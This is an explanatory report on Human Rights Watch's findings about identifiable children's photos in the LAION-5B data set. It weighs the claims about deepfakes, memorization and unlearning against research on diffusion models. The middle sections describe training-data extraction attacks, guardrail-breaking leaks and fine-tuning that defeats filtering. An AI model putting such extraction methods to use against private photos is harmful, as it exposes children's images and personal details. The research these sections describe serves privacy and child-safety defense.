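# Hye Jung Han on the harms of children's photos in AI training data

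## What did Hye Jung Han find, and what harms does Han say follow?

Image generators are AI models that make new pictures from a text description or an existing picture. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web, including family photos. One such collection is LAION-5B, a public data set of 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. In 2024 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published two investigations of LAION-5B by Hye Jung Han, who found links to identifiable photos of Brazilian and Australian children. Han argues that models trained on such photos help people make sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of a real, recognizable person naked or in a sexual act), that the models can leak private material, and that training on a photo cannot be undone.

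Han is a children's rights and technology researcher and advocate at Human Rights Watch. Her staff biography, Human Rights Watch's *Hye Jung Han*, lists earlier work at UNICEF, where she advised teams on the ethical use of data and technology. Roytburg (2024) reported in *AI models illegally training on real children, including for explicit materials* that Han turned to training data because the deepfakes pupils were making of Brazilian classmates looked so realistic that she wanted to know what made them possible.

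### From a family blog to a model

Suppose a parent puts a photo on a blog. The page's code contains the image file's address and often "alt-text", a short description for screen readers and search engines. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008, copies the page into one of its roughly monthly snapshots, each of about 3 billion pages. LAION took its links from that archive.

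*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team then filtered the images. Their software selected images that had alt-text, tried to identify the language of the text, and temporarily downloaded each image to check it. It dropped pairs with captions under five characters or image files under five kilobytes. It then scored the remaining pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture, and dropped those that scored too low. The filtering removed around 90 percent of some 50 billion images. It left 2.32 billion pairs with English captions, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not determine. The team also tried to screen out illegal content and tagged likely pornography, but none of the filters the paper describes removed ordinary photos of children.

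For each image-caption pair, LAION published the link, the caption, the image's dimensions and a few machine-made scores, but not the image itself. Anyone training a model has to download the images from the original sites, which Schuhmann and colleagues thought feasible in seven days on ten machines. Any photo a family had deleted by then would be missing, but those still online would be paired with their captions, so a name and a place that a parent typed for relatives could become training text too. LAION recommended the data set for academic research only.

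### The two investigations

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of children from at least 10 Brazilian states. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported another 190, of children from every Australian state and territory. The photos show children from birth to the end of school, including newborns in the gloved hands of doctors, small children at birthday cakes or dancing in their underwear at home, pupils giving a presentation, and girls in swimsuits at a school swimming carnival. Some of the Australian photos show First Nations children, and the captions name the children's peoples, including the Arrernte, Tiwi and Warlpiri.

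Some children's names appeared in the caption or web address of the image, and many photos came with a time and a place. One Brazilian photo shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. From the caption and information embedded in the file, Human Rights Watch could identify both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital in Santa Catarina. The caption of a photo from Perth gives the full names of two boys, their ages (three and four), and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch did not find that information anywhere else online.

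Families had posted many of these photos on personal blogs and on photo- and video-sharing sites, in some cases a decade before LAION-5B existed. Schools and hired photographers had uploaded others. Human Rights Watch could not find many of them through an ordinary online search. One image, of two boys pulling faces, came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The uploader had set the video to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results. LAION told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that everything Human Rights Watch had found was publicly available. A photo can be publicly available and still hard to find. Anyone with the address of an unlisted video, including a crawler, can open it without a password, but a stranger without the address is unlikely to come across it. Han objects to the loss of that obscurity, which LAION's answer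 does not address.

According to Human Rights Watch, LAION confirmed on 1 June that the data set contained the photos and promised to remove them. But LAION (2024) says that only some of the 399 links Han reported contained private information when checked, and that it removed every match as a precaution. LAION also urged families to take children's photos off the public web. In Ars Technica's *AI trains on kids’ photos even when parents use strict privacy settings* (2024), Han called this advice "not just unrealistic, but frankly, outrageous."

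That September, Han counted children instead of photos, reporting 362 in Australia and 358 in Brazil. The figures appeared in Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, which her biography lists among her articles. Her two investigations had found 360 photos, so the 720 are most likely the children shown in them. That would average two children per photo, which is plausible because many of the photos showed siblings and school events, but Han did not explain how she made the count. The number 358 also appears in LAION's log, in an entry dated 30 May 2024, as the number of links Han sent in a second report, after 41 in the first. LAION did not record which countries the links concerned, so it is unclear whether the two figures are connected.

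### How far the sample reaches

Human Rights Watch said it reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of the data set's 5.85 billion images in both its Brazilian and Australian investigations. That percentage equals 5,850 images, the number Information Age gives for the Australian search. Lavoipierre (2024) gives the same number in *The World's Largest AI Models Were Trained Using Images of Australian Children*, a report for the broadcaster ABC. It is unclear whether the Brazilian photos came from the same 5,850 images.

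Human Rights Watch called its count of 190 photos "likely to be a significant undercount", and this is sound however Han picked the images she looked at. The photos she found set a minimum. The true number could be close to 190 only if she had found almost every photo of an Australian child in the data set while looking at a millionth of it, which is unlikely even if she was searching for such photos.

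Han's counts can't be scaled up to estimate a total because she did not draw the images at random. Multiplying by a million would give about 190 million links to photos of Australian children in LAION-5B and 170 million to photos of Brazilian children. The Australian figure is very hard to believe, since it would mean seven photos of children for every one of the country's roughly 27 million inhabitants.

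Han's figures also suggest that her samples were not all random. Before the two investigations, she made a smaller search, and in Just Security's *Children's Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation* she reported that 41 of 600 images, or 6.8 percent, were photos of children from any country. The later rates are 3.2 percent for Australian children and 2.9 percent for Brazilian children. If all three samples were random, two countries with under 3 percent of the world's population would supply nine in ten of the children's photos in LAION-5B.

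Neither of the two investigations describes how Han chose the images. The closest thing to a description is her mention to Ars Technica of a "random sample size of about 5,000 photos". Lavoipierre adds that the images covered all sorts of subjects, from potatoes to planets. LAION dismissed them to Information Age as "very small, handpicked samples", without explaining how it knew. Han may have meant "random" in the everyday sense of having no fixed plan. LAION offered a tool that searched for images matching typed words, and images gathered that way would include far more children than a blind draw, but no source reports whether Han used it. Until someone publishes the procedure, her remark to Lavoipierre that children "seem to be over-represented" in the data set is unsupported. Her finding that the data set contains the photos, with names attached, does not depend on how she sampled it.

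### Which photos reached a model

Developers trained models on parts of LAION-5B, so a photo linked in the data set was not necessarily used to train a particular model. The best-documented case is the first version of Stable Diffusion. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its files. It is also a diffusion model, meaning that its developers trained it to remove noise from pictures until it could make a picture from noise alone. CompVis, the research group behind the model, describes the training stages in a technical document, the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*.

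The first stage of training ran for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B. At 2,048 images a step, the batch size given on the model card, it used about 485 million images, at most about a fifth of the 2.32 billion available. The second stage ran for 194,000 steps on a high-resolution subset of 170 million images, each at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which was enough to go through the subset more than twice. For the later releases of version 1, the developers returned to the English part and used only images that software rated as attractive, reasonably large and probably free of watermarks.

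Most of the photos of Australian children presumably had English captions, so they were in the pool for the first stage. Each had roughly a one-in-five chance of being used in that stage, and further chances later if it was large or attractive enough. If the links still worked, some of the 190 photos were very probably used.

The case is weaker for Brazil. Photos with Portuguese captions fall into the part for other languages. Portuguese is not among the five most common languages there, so it accounts for at most 6.3 percent of that part, or about 142 million pairs. Neither the first stage nor the later releases used that part. The high-resolution stage may have, since CompVis describes its images as drawn from LAION-5B without mentioning language. But elsewhere on the same card, CompVis gives the training data as "LAION-2B (en) and subsets thereof", which is English only, and Webster (2023),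 in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also treats the English part as the training set. The documentation therefore leaves it unclear whether the high-resolution stage included other languages. Brazilian photos also don't always have Portuguese captions. A caption with only a child's name and a hospital's name could easily have been classified as undetermined or English.

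Other models are harder to check. Stability AI, the company that sells Stable Diffusion, told Ars Technica that its models had trained on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B, but did not say how it was filtered. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, says Midjourney, another popular image generator, was trained partly on LAION-5B. Webster lists Midjourney's training set as unknown, but found that the model reproduces some of the same images as models known to have trained on the English part of LAION-5B.

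In September, Han wrote on behalf of Human Rights Watch that the images of all 720 children "were used to train AI models". Her research documents that links to the images were in LAION-5B. Some of the Australian photos were probably used in training, but for many of the Brazilian ones this is unclear. Human Rights Watch has not published which part of the data set each photo was in.

### The three claims

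Human Rights Watch wants governments to ban scraping children's personal data into AI systems and digitally replicating children's likenesses without consent. It supports these bans with three claims about what happens after training.

The first harm concerns deepfakes. Human Rights Watch says that training on photos of real children enables models to make "convincing clones of any child" from a handful of photos or even one. The victims are therefore mostly children outside the data set, since anyone with a picture of a child can supply it to the model. Human Rights Watch also says that the presence of Brazilian children in LAION-5B contributes to models' ability to produce realistic imagery of Brazilian children, and that this "substantially amplifies the existing risk" that someone will take a child's likeness and manipulate it. Han went further in conversation with Roytburg, saying that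 the photos she found "absolutely contributed" to a model's ability to make realistic images of Brazilian children, including sexually explicit ones. She told Lavoipierre that a model learns sexualized poses from one kind of image and the look of real Australian children from another, then combines the two.

The second claimed harm is leakage, which puts the children in the photos themselves at risk. Human Rights Watch wrote that AI models, including those trained on LAION-5B, are "notorious for leaking private information". It said they can reproduce identical copies of their training material, including medical records and photos of real people, and that users have repeatedly broken the guardrails companies set up to prevent this. LAION denies that models trained on its data set can reproduce personal data verbatim.

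The third claim first appeared in the Australian investigation. Human Rights Watch wrote that current models "cannot forget data they were trained on", even if someone later removes the data from the training set. It saw a particular harm to Indigenous Australians, because many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of the dead during periods of mourning. Han repeated the claim in September, after LAION had removed the links, writing for Human Rights Watch that models trained on the earlier version of the data set "cannot forget the now removed images".

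## Do children's photos in training data help people make sexualized deepfakes of real children?

### The incidents

Human Rights Watch cites reports from at least 85 girls in six Brazilian states (Alagoas, Minas Gerais, Pernambuco, Rio de Janeiro, Rio Grande do Sul and São Paulo) that classmates harassed them. The classmates took photos from the girls' social media profiles, used AI tools to turn them into sexualized deepfakes, and circulated the fakes online. These cases led Han to examine the training data. In June 2024, about 50 girls in Melbourne reported that someone had done the same with their profile photos.

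Human Rights Watch does not name the tools or report a legal outcome in either country. Australia's attorney general at the time noted that the Criminal Code already treated such images of children as child abuse material. Global Voices' *A warning on how AI and deepfakes can become an ’excessive risk‘* (2026) describes two cases in Brazil. Parents at a school in Rio de Janeiro went to the police in November 2023, and pupils in Mato Grosso were expelled for posting AI images of a teacher and other pupils in online pornography communities. The Rio girls may be among the 85 girls Han reports, but Mato Grosso is not one of the six states she lists.

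Similar cases have continued. *Violência de Gênero* (2026), a digest of press reports compiled by the Brazilian digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, describes a police investigation at private schools in Mato Grosso. More than 20 families complained, the victims were 15 to 17 years old, and police seized phones. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Intimate Images of Minors Investigated in Brazil* (2026) records that a school in Governador Valadares, Minas Gerais, suspended four pupils over fake intimate images of classmates and that police opened an investigation.

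Estimates of the number of victims differ enormously. SaferNet Brasil, a nonprofit that runs a hotline for online crimes, found sexualized deepfakes in schools in 10 of Brazil's 27 states. It identified 173 victims, all female, including some teachers, according to Coalizão Direitos na Rede. *Online sexual violence affects 1 in 5 adolescents in Brazil* (Freire, 2026) reports on a survey of Brazilians aged 12 to 17 by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT. In it, 3 percent said that within a one-year period someone had used AI to make fake sexual content from their pictures. By the survey's estimate, one in five adolescents is about three million people, so 3 percent would be roughly 450,000.

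Much of that gap probably exists because many victims tell no one. A third of the adolescents in the survey who had suffered some form of online sexual violence had not told anyone. In the survey's full report, UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026), Brazil's justice ministry acknowledges that it has no comprehensive figures, which it attributes to patchy reporting or underreporting of these crimes. Press counts are also incomplete. A world map of school cases in Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* links to 88 incidents in 28 countries, but many of the underlying articles don't give the number of victims.

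Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety commissioner, received over 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff. The accounts misused images from schools' official websites and social media pages. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that much of the content was AI-generated, including sexualized deepfakes and face swaps, and that it showed both children and staff. The reports can't be used to count children in deepfakes, because one report may concern several people, only a teacher, or an image made without AI.

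### Supplied photos and training photos

A child's photo can contribute to a deepfake in two ways. Someone can supply it to a tool as the picture of the victim, or a developer can include it among the millions of training images from which a model learns what children look like.

The Brazilian and Melbourne incidents directly show only that people supplied photos of their victims. Tools that "undress" people always work from one or more pictures of a real person, according to SaferNet Brasil's *Rostos Fabricados* (2026), a study of AI-enabled sexual violence in Brazilian schools. The likeness comes from the supplied picture, so a girl can become a victim even if LAION-5B contains no photo of her. Having a baby photo in the data set also doesn't make a girl an easier target for her classmates.

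LAION's advice to take children's photos off the public web makes most sense as a way of limiting which photos people can supply to deepfake tools. The eSafety commissioner gave schools similar advice in July 2026, urging them to review how they share images. Following this advice would help against strangers, but less against classmates, who can often see a private profile or take a photo themselves.

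Han's claim is about the training photos. SaferNet Brasil's *Nota Técnica 02/2025* (2025) explains that a model learns from such images where shadows fall, how the outline of a face forms, and where the eyes usually sit in relation to the nose. It learns these general patterns from millions of examples and can apply them to new pictures. The patterns can also matter when someone supplies a photo, because the model has to fill in whatever the photo does not show and make it look real.

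Han told Roytburg that the photos she found had "absolutely contributed" to realistic fakes of Brazilian children, but she did not specify which model she meant. Her claim applies to the schoolgirls' deepfakes only if the tools used to make them were built on a model trained on those photos, and the photos made a noticeable difference to that model.

No account of the school incidents links the tools to LAION-5B, though there is some circumstantial evidence. SaferNet Brasil describes "undressing" apps in general as built on open-source diffusion models trained on pornographic images, but does not say which data set the images came from. Human Rights Watch says that people have used LAION-trained tools to make explicit images of children from innocuous photos, but does not connect this to the girls in Brazil or Melbourne. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material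 Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on LAION-5B are also popular with people who make sexual abuse images. Some of the pupils quite likely used a tool derived from such a model, but this is a guess in any particular case.

The 170 Brazilian photos would have been a tiny part of the training. If all of them were in the first stage of training for Stable Diffusion, which is doubtful because many probably had Portuguese captions, they would have made up about one in 2.9 million of the images. Every training image adjusts a model slightly, so any of the photos that were used did contribute, but so did every unrelated image. Han's argument is much stronger if the 170 photos stand for all the photos of children in the data set, most of which nobody has counted.

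### How a model combines what it has learned

Han told the broadcaster ABC that a model learns sexualized poses from some images and the look of children from others. Her explanation is consistent with the research. A model trained on some pictures of dogs and others of skateboards can often draw a dog on a skateboard. Creţu and colleagues explain that, in the same way, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, even if its training data included no images of abuse.

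LAION-5B also contained images of abuse. In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding more than 1,000 in LAION's data. He used software that looks for pictures similar to ones already on file (Jones, 2023, *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children*). This method would miss abuse images unlike any on file, so the true number was probably higher. LAION took its data sets offline and said it had used "rigorous filters" before releasing them.

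Removing those images matters for the survivors in them. Human Rights Watch says people have used LAION-trained tools to make new explicit images of children whose abuse was in the data set. But removing only the illegal images leaves ordinary photos of children and adult sexual images in the training data, and a model can combine what it learns from both to produce sexualized images of children.

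A developer could try to remove either explicit images or images of children from the training data. The makers of the second version of Stable Diffusion left out images that software had scored as very likely to be explicit, but researchers later showed that the models could still produce explicit content. Two child-safety organizations, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend removing images of children from any data set that includes adult sexual content. Their reasoning, like Han's, is that an innocent photo can help a model make a sexual image. Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the two groups' recommendations.

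### Training a model without the children

To test how well this works, Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children, using images that people had labeled by hand. The best method found 93.9 percent of the images with children. It also flagged 35 percent of the images without children, so a developer who used it would throw away many harmless images.

About 7 percent of the images in one of the test collections showed a child, close to the 6.8 percent that Han found in her small first search of LAION-5B. If the rate is similar in the English part of LAION-5B, that part has about 160 million images of children, and the best detector, with its miss rate of 6 percent, would miss nearly 10 million of them.

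The team then trained image generators from scratch in pairs, one on a full collection of images and one on the same collection after filtering. They did this with two collections, one of 2.3 million captioned images from the web and one of 34 million images with human faces from an earlier LAION data set. Making abuse images for the test would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Generating this image also requires a model to combine two things, and glasses, like nudity, can change how recognizable a person is and how childlike they look.

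Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of attempts that gave at least a 95 percent chance of producing one or more such pictures. The filtered models took 12 attempts with the web collection and 9 with the faces. A result of 12 attempts means that about 22 percent of the pictures still showed what the filter was meant to prevent. An automated search for better descriptions reduced the numbers to 9 and 7.

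Filtering did make raters less confident that the models' pictures showed a child with glasses, and the children they did see looked much older. Their average apparent age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 years with the web collection, and from 7.4 to 15.4 with the faces. This is good evidence for the general version of Han's claim, that photos of children in bulk help a model depict children, especially young ones. But the result offers little reassurance to pupils like those in Mato Grosso, who were 15 to 17, because the filtered models could still depict 15-year-olds.

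These results apply to a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and when the team trained the filtered models on a small set of children's photos, the protection nearly vanished. The models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, although the children still looked about three years older.

Better detection would not solve that problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested an existing model on a cartoon creature that first appeared after the model was trained. The model could not draw the creature from any description they tried. After further training on pictures of the creature, it drew the creature wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

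One of their experiments closely resembles what happened in the schools. The team chose three child actors who had become famous only after the training images were collected, and whom the models could not depict by name. They then used a few photos of each child to adapt both filtered and unfiltered models to produce images of that child. Raters found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of model captured the child's likeness. With only three children and five raters, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The filtered models had also been trained on images of children that the detector missed, so the result does not show that a model trained on no images of children could do as well. Still, it counts against the idea that filtering would protect a particular child from someone who has her photos.

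The study's main weakness is its use of glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Glasses are a much simpler addition to a picture, and the pictures mostly showed faces, so sexual images might be harder to produce with a filtered model than these results suggest. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot check this. However, their models were trained on far fewer images than commercial ones, and they expect filtering to work less well at larger scale because more photos of children would slip through.

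Filtering also had side effects. The models trained on filtered faces were worse at generating playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures had children in them and had been removed. When prompted for a mother, the models trained on either filtered collection generated older women.

### What a single photo adds

Creţu and colleagues' results suggest that one photo has a negligible effect, though they did not measure this. In the web collection, the model could still generate an image of a child wearing glasses after the filter had removed all but about 9,800 of some 160,000 images of children. Removing one family's photo from LAION-5B, or all 360 that Han found, could hardly make a detectable difference to a model's ability to depict children. "Absolutely contributed" is therefore too strong for the photos Han found, though it is reasonable for children's photos as a whole.

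Human Rights Watch's narrower claim, about Brazilian children, is harder to assess because the filtering experiments did not separate children by country. Photos of Brazilian children are scarcer than photos of children in general, so each one may do more to teach a model what a Brazilian classroom or school uniform looks like. Any such effect should be largest when someone asks for an imaginary Brazilian child using only text, and smaller in a deepfake of a classmate, because the photo supplied already shows what she looks like.

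Removing the photos from the data set would not have stopped the abuse in the schools, because the pupils had their classmates' pictures and tools to alter them. A wider measure, such as the scraping ban Human Rights Watch wants, could make future closed models somewhat worse at depicting young children, but it would not affect the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

Human Rights Watch calls laws against sexualized deepfakes urgent, but says they "only tackle one symptom of the deeper problem" that children's data is unprotected. For deepfakes of classmates, the evidence suggests that the tools matter more than the training data. In February 2026, INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse images, and other child-protection groups called for a worldwide ban on "undressing" apps. SaferNet Brasil, which signed the appeal, considers these apps the most worrying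 part of the trade it studied because anyone with a photo and an internet connection can use one.

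## Can a trained model reproduce a child's photo or reveal private details?

In a 2024 submission on Brazil to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, Human Rights Watch wrote that AI models, including those trained on LAION-5B, "can reproduce identical copies" of their training material. LAION disputed that such models could reproduce personal data verbatim. In July 2024 it gave Information Age a weaker denial, which the magazine paraphrased as saying that the models could not leak private information or "easily" reproduce identical copies.

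### What the data set gave away, and what a model could

Han traced the names, hospital and preschool through the data set's captions and information in the photo files. This didn't require an AI model, so it is evidence that the data set leaked private details, but not evidence about whether a trained model would.

An image generator turns text into pictures, so it could leak a near-copy of a photo, including the child's face and surroundings, but not the caption. In most extraction studies, researchers prompt the model with the photo's original caption. Someone who tried this with the photo of the two boys in Perth would already have to know their names, and would learn what they looked like. A near-copy could still reveal details visible in the picture, such as the crest on a school uniform.

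### Getting photos out of Stable Diffusion

Human Rights Watch bases its claim about copies on *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), often cited as Carlini et al. The team counted a training image as memorized if they could get the model to produce a picture within a pixel distance of 0.15 from it. For two images *a* and *b* with *d* pixel values each, the distance is √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²/d), which ranges from 0 for identical images to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

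This definition is strict. Stable Diffusion can draw a recognizable Barack Obama, but the picture does not count as memorized because the nearest training images are more than 0.3 away. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that new pictures of a real person can also harm privacy. This risk is probably lower for a child who isn't a public figure, since a model would presumably need many photos captioned with the child's name to learn the face.

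The team selected the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates. They gave each caption to Stable Diffusion 500 times, which produced 175 million pictures. A model normally draws something different each time, so they flagged any caption for which at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly the same. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images and counted 94 extracted images using a distance measure, or 109 when judging by eye. In 58 percent of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognizable person.

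That is about one success for every 3,200 images tried, among the images the model was most likely to copy. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. Because the team had chosen heavily duplicated images, this result alone can't show that rarer ones are safe. Models sometimes store unusual images individually, so the team also tried the 10,000 images that least resembled anything else in the data, and extracted none. If more than about 3 in 10,000 of these images had been extractable by this method, the team would very probably have extracted at least one.

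Google's Imagen did worse than Stable Diffusion, reproducing three of the 500 most unusual images in its training data, each of which appeared there only once. Imagen had 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. Nasr and colleagues think Imagen was more prone to memorize because it was larger and was trained for longer on a smaller data set.

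### A photo on a family blog

LAION's denial is too broad. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, and a photo of a recognizable person is personal data. No extracted picture matched its original pixel for pixel, although the distance was under 0.05 for the closest matches. LAION could use this to defend the word "verbatim", but by the same standard Human Rights Watch's "identical" is wrong too, and the difference hardly matters to the person in the photo.

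LAION's weaker denial, the one with "easily" in it, was already out of date when LAION made it. It fairly described an earlier attack that needed 175 million pictures. But in 2023 Webster had noticed that memorized images appear almost complete after the first step of noise removal, while other pictures are still a blur. Checking for this takes about 2,000 times less computation than the earlier attack, and it found a similar number of exact copies.

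The risk from Stable Diffusion looks low for a photo that a family posted once on a blog. A toddler at a birthday cake is not an unusual image, so the photo has neither of the features that make copying likely. However, a photo that few people have seen may still exist in several copies. A blog can show the same picture on its front page, in a monthly archive and beside other posts, and a school may upload it again every year, though a hundred copies of one family picture would be a lot. Almost a third of the two billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B are near-duplicates, according to earlier work that Webster cites. Human Rights Watch has not said how many copies there were of the photos Han found.

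Captions could add to the risk. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, cite earlier research that found specific captions to be a major cause of memorization. The caption of the Perth photo is very specific, since it identifies both boys. It is unclear whether a specific caption is enough to cause memorization when there is only one copy of the photo.

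### Human Rights Watch's footnotes

Human Rights Watch says the identical copies that models produce include "medical records and photos of real people." Nasr and colleagues' results support the claim about photos. For the medical records, the footnote adds a 2022 Ars Technica article headlined "Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set", but the artist found those photos in a data set, not in a model's output. Nasr and colleagues also mention that LAION's data contained leaked medical images of several patients, but they describe the images they extracted as mostly people, products, logos and art. They warn that a future model trained on medical images would probably leak them, while Human Rights Watch presents this as something models already do.

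To support its claim about broken guardrails, the submission again cites Nasr and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, along with news reports about Nvidia's AI software and OpenAI's custom chatbots. The study is good evidence that AI companies can fail to prevent leaks, but ChatGPT is a language model, which stores and repeats text, so the study is not good evidence that an image generator will reproduce a child's photo. The attack on Stable Diffusion used ordinary captions, so it did not have to break any guardrail.

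### Why duplicates lead to copying

*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) explains why the number of copies matters so much. It starts from an ideal noise remover that takes a noisy picture and returns a weighted average of all the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the picture. When there is little noise, the closest image dominates. When there is a lot, the average takes in many images, so a single photo of a toddler is blended with photos of other toddlers. A photo that is in the data 100 times counts 100 times in the average, so it still strongly affects the result at noise levels where a single copy no longer would. So does an image that is very different from all the others, because it has no similar images to blend with.

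The team tested this on small models. In one experiment, they repeated 64 of the 50,000 training images between 2 and 800 times each, and a third of the model's outputs were copies of those 64. In another, they added new images to a set of 10,000, with between 1 and 32 copies of each. An added image appeared among 100,000 outputs only if the training set held about eight or more copies of it. That threshold does not carry over to Stable Diffusion, whose training set was tens of thousands of times larger. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), a model likewise copied the duplicated images and otherwise produced new pictures, so a model that rarely copies can still reproduce a particular photo.

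Some of the rare images left a trace in the model even though they never appeared in its output. López Amado and colleagues test for this by running a photo through the noise remover repeatedly to see whether the model keeps returning it. Among the added images that never appeared, the test flagged between 22 and 88 percent, depending on how unusual they were, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The test can indicate that a child's picture was in the training data, but a stranger can't use it to obtain the picture, because anyone running the test must already have the photo.

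Models don't copy every duplicated image, partly because of how they use captions. At each step in generating a picture, a text-to-image model makes one prediction with the caption and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) prove for an idealized model that if it has learned one pairing of caption and image well enough, the prediction with the caption is close to the training image from the first step. The prediction without the caption is close to the average of all training images. Exaggerating the difference therefore pushes the picture toward the training image, and later steps build on that. This fits Webster's finding that exactly copied images tended to have duplicates with the same caption. A model is probably more likely to copy a school photo that appears twenty times with the same caption than one that appears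 twenty times with different captions.

An accident of design contributed to the copying of training images by version 1 of Stable Diffusion. The model lengthens every short prompt to 77 units by repeating a marker for the end of the text. That marker also carries a summary of the whole prompt, so the model receives the summary dozens of times. Kim and No replaced the repeated markers with different filler and hid the original marker, which suppressed copying without making the pictures worse.

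### Newer and larger models

Exact copying seems to have become rarer. Webster extracted 71 exact copies from the first version of Stable Diffusion and at most four from the second, whose developers had removed duplicates before training. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) also describes exact copying as much rarer in newer models trained on deduplicated data, but it cites Webster, so it is not independent evidence. Kim and No report that changing the text encoder in version 2.1 also removed the repeated marker, and that this substantially reduced exact copying. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing duplicates.

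*MMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for image and language models, reports the opposite trend. Later versions of Stable Diffusion memorized more, and version 2 memorized the most of all the models tested. But the models mainly memorized concepts, such as a famous painting or the Getty Images watermark, and memorized exact pixels less. A newer model could easily be better at reproducing a well-known painting and worse at reproducing a particular photo. The pixel results are more relevant to a private family's picture.

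Removing duplicates also misses images that are only partly the same. Online shops often photograph one person in a blank T-shirt and paste thousands of designs onto the picture. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, tried 108 ordinary product phrases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 43 of them produced at least one recognizable shop image. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced a real person's face without naming anyone. Yarkoni and colleagues got similar copies from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1, though fewer than from older models. By this logic, a child who modeled for a clothing site is at much greater risk than one pictured on a family blog, and a stranger could come across the child's face without looking for it.

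A model built from an older one can also inherit its memorized images. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, designed an audit that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent. They applied it to 61 images that other researchers had identified as memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4, and confirmed 36. A popular model that hobbyists adapted from version 1.5 reproduced 29 of the same 36. Most of these were copies of an image's layout. Only 39 of 1,826 pictures were pixel-level copies, and they came from five images. A layout copy may keep a child's pose and the room behind them but change the face.

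Larger models memorize more if the training data stays the same. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small models on up to 32,768 pictures of faces. The models learned to draw good faces early and began to copy only later. The time until copying began increased in proportion to the number of training images and decreased in proportion to the width of the network. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, likewise found that a larger model can memorize a larger training set, and that copying fades as the data grows beyond that. One of Majhi and Bagchi's small models copied in 401 of 500 outputs when trained on 200 images, in two when trained on 1,000, and in none when trained on 5,000. Companies have increased both model size and data, which have opposite effects on copying,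 so we can't tell from these results whether today's commercial generators copy more than Stable Diffusion did.

The model's design also matters. Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece, as a language model adds words. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) extracted 698 training images from the largest generator of this kind they tested, which has 2.1 billion parameters, and none from its smaller versions. That is far more than anyone had extracted from Stable Diffusion, and it took only 5,000 attempts. But the researchers used the training images to choose their targets, and gave the model the beginning of each one to complete. The result shows how much such a model can store, but a stranger who has no part of a child's photo could not use this method to get it.

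Testing directly whether a model reproduces the photos Han found would take little computing. Human Rights Watch has the captions, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is free to download. Giving it each of the 360 captions 500 times would produce 180,000 pictures, about a thousandth of what Nasr and colleagues generated. In Majhi and Bagchi's audit, generating two pictures for each training image confirmed about as many memorized images as using all the generated pictures. Human Rights Watch has not reported such a test, and its submission gives no example of a model reproducing any of the children's photos.

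## Can a trained model be made to forget a child's photo?

Human Rights Watch offers little support for its claim that current models "cannot forget" their training data. In evidence to an Australian parliamentary committee, Human Rights Watch (2024) footnoted the claims on either side of this one but gave no source for it.

The First Nations mourning restrictions that Human Rights Watch cites apply only after a death, which may come years after a developer trained a model on the person's childhood photo. A website can take the photo down for the mourning period and put it back afterwards, but nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Human Rights Watch does not describe a case in which a model reproduced such a photo, and a model is unlikely to copy a picture that was online only once. If one did, the family would have no obvious way to stop it.

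### What LAION's removal changed

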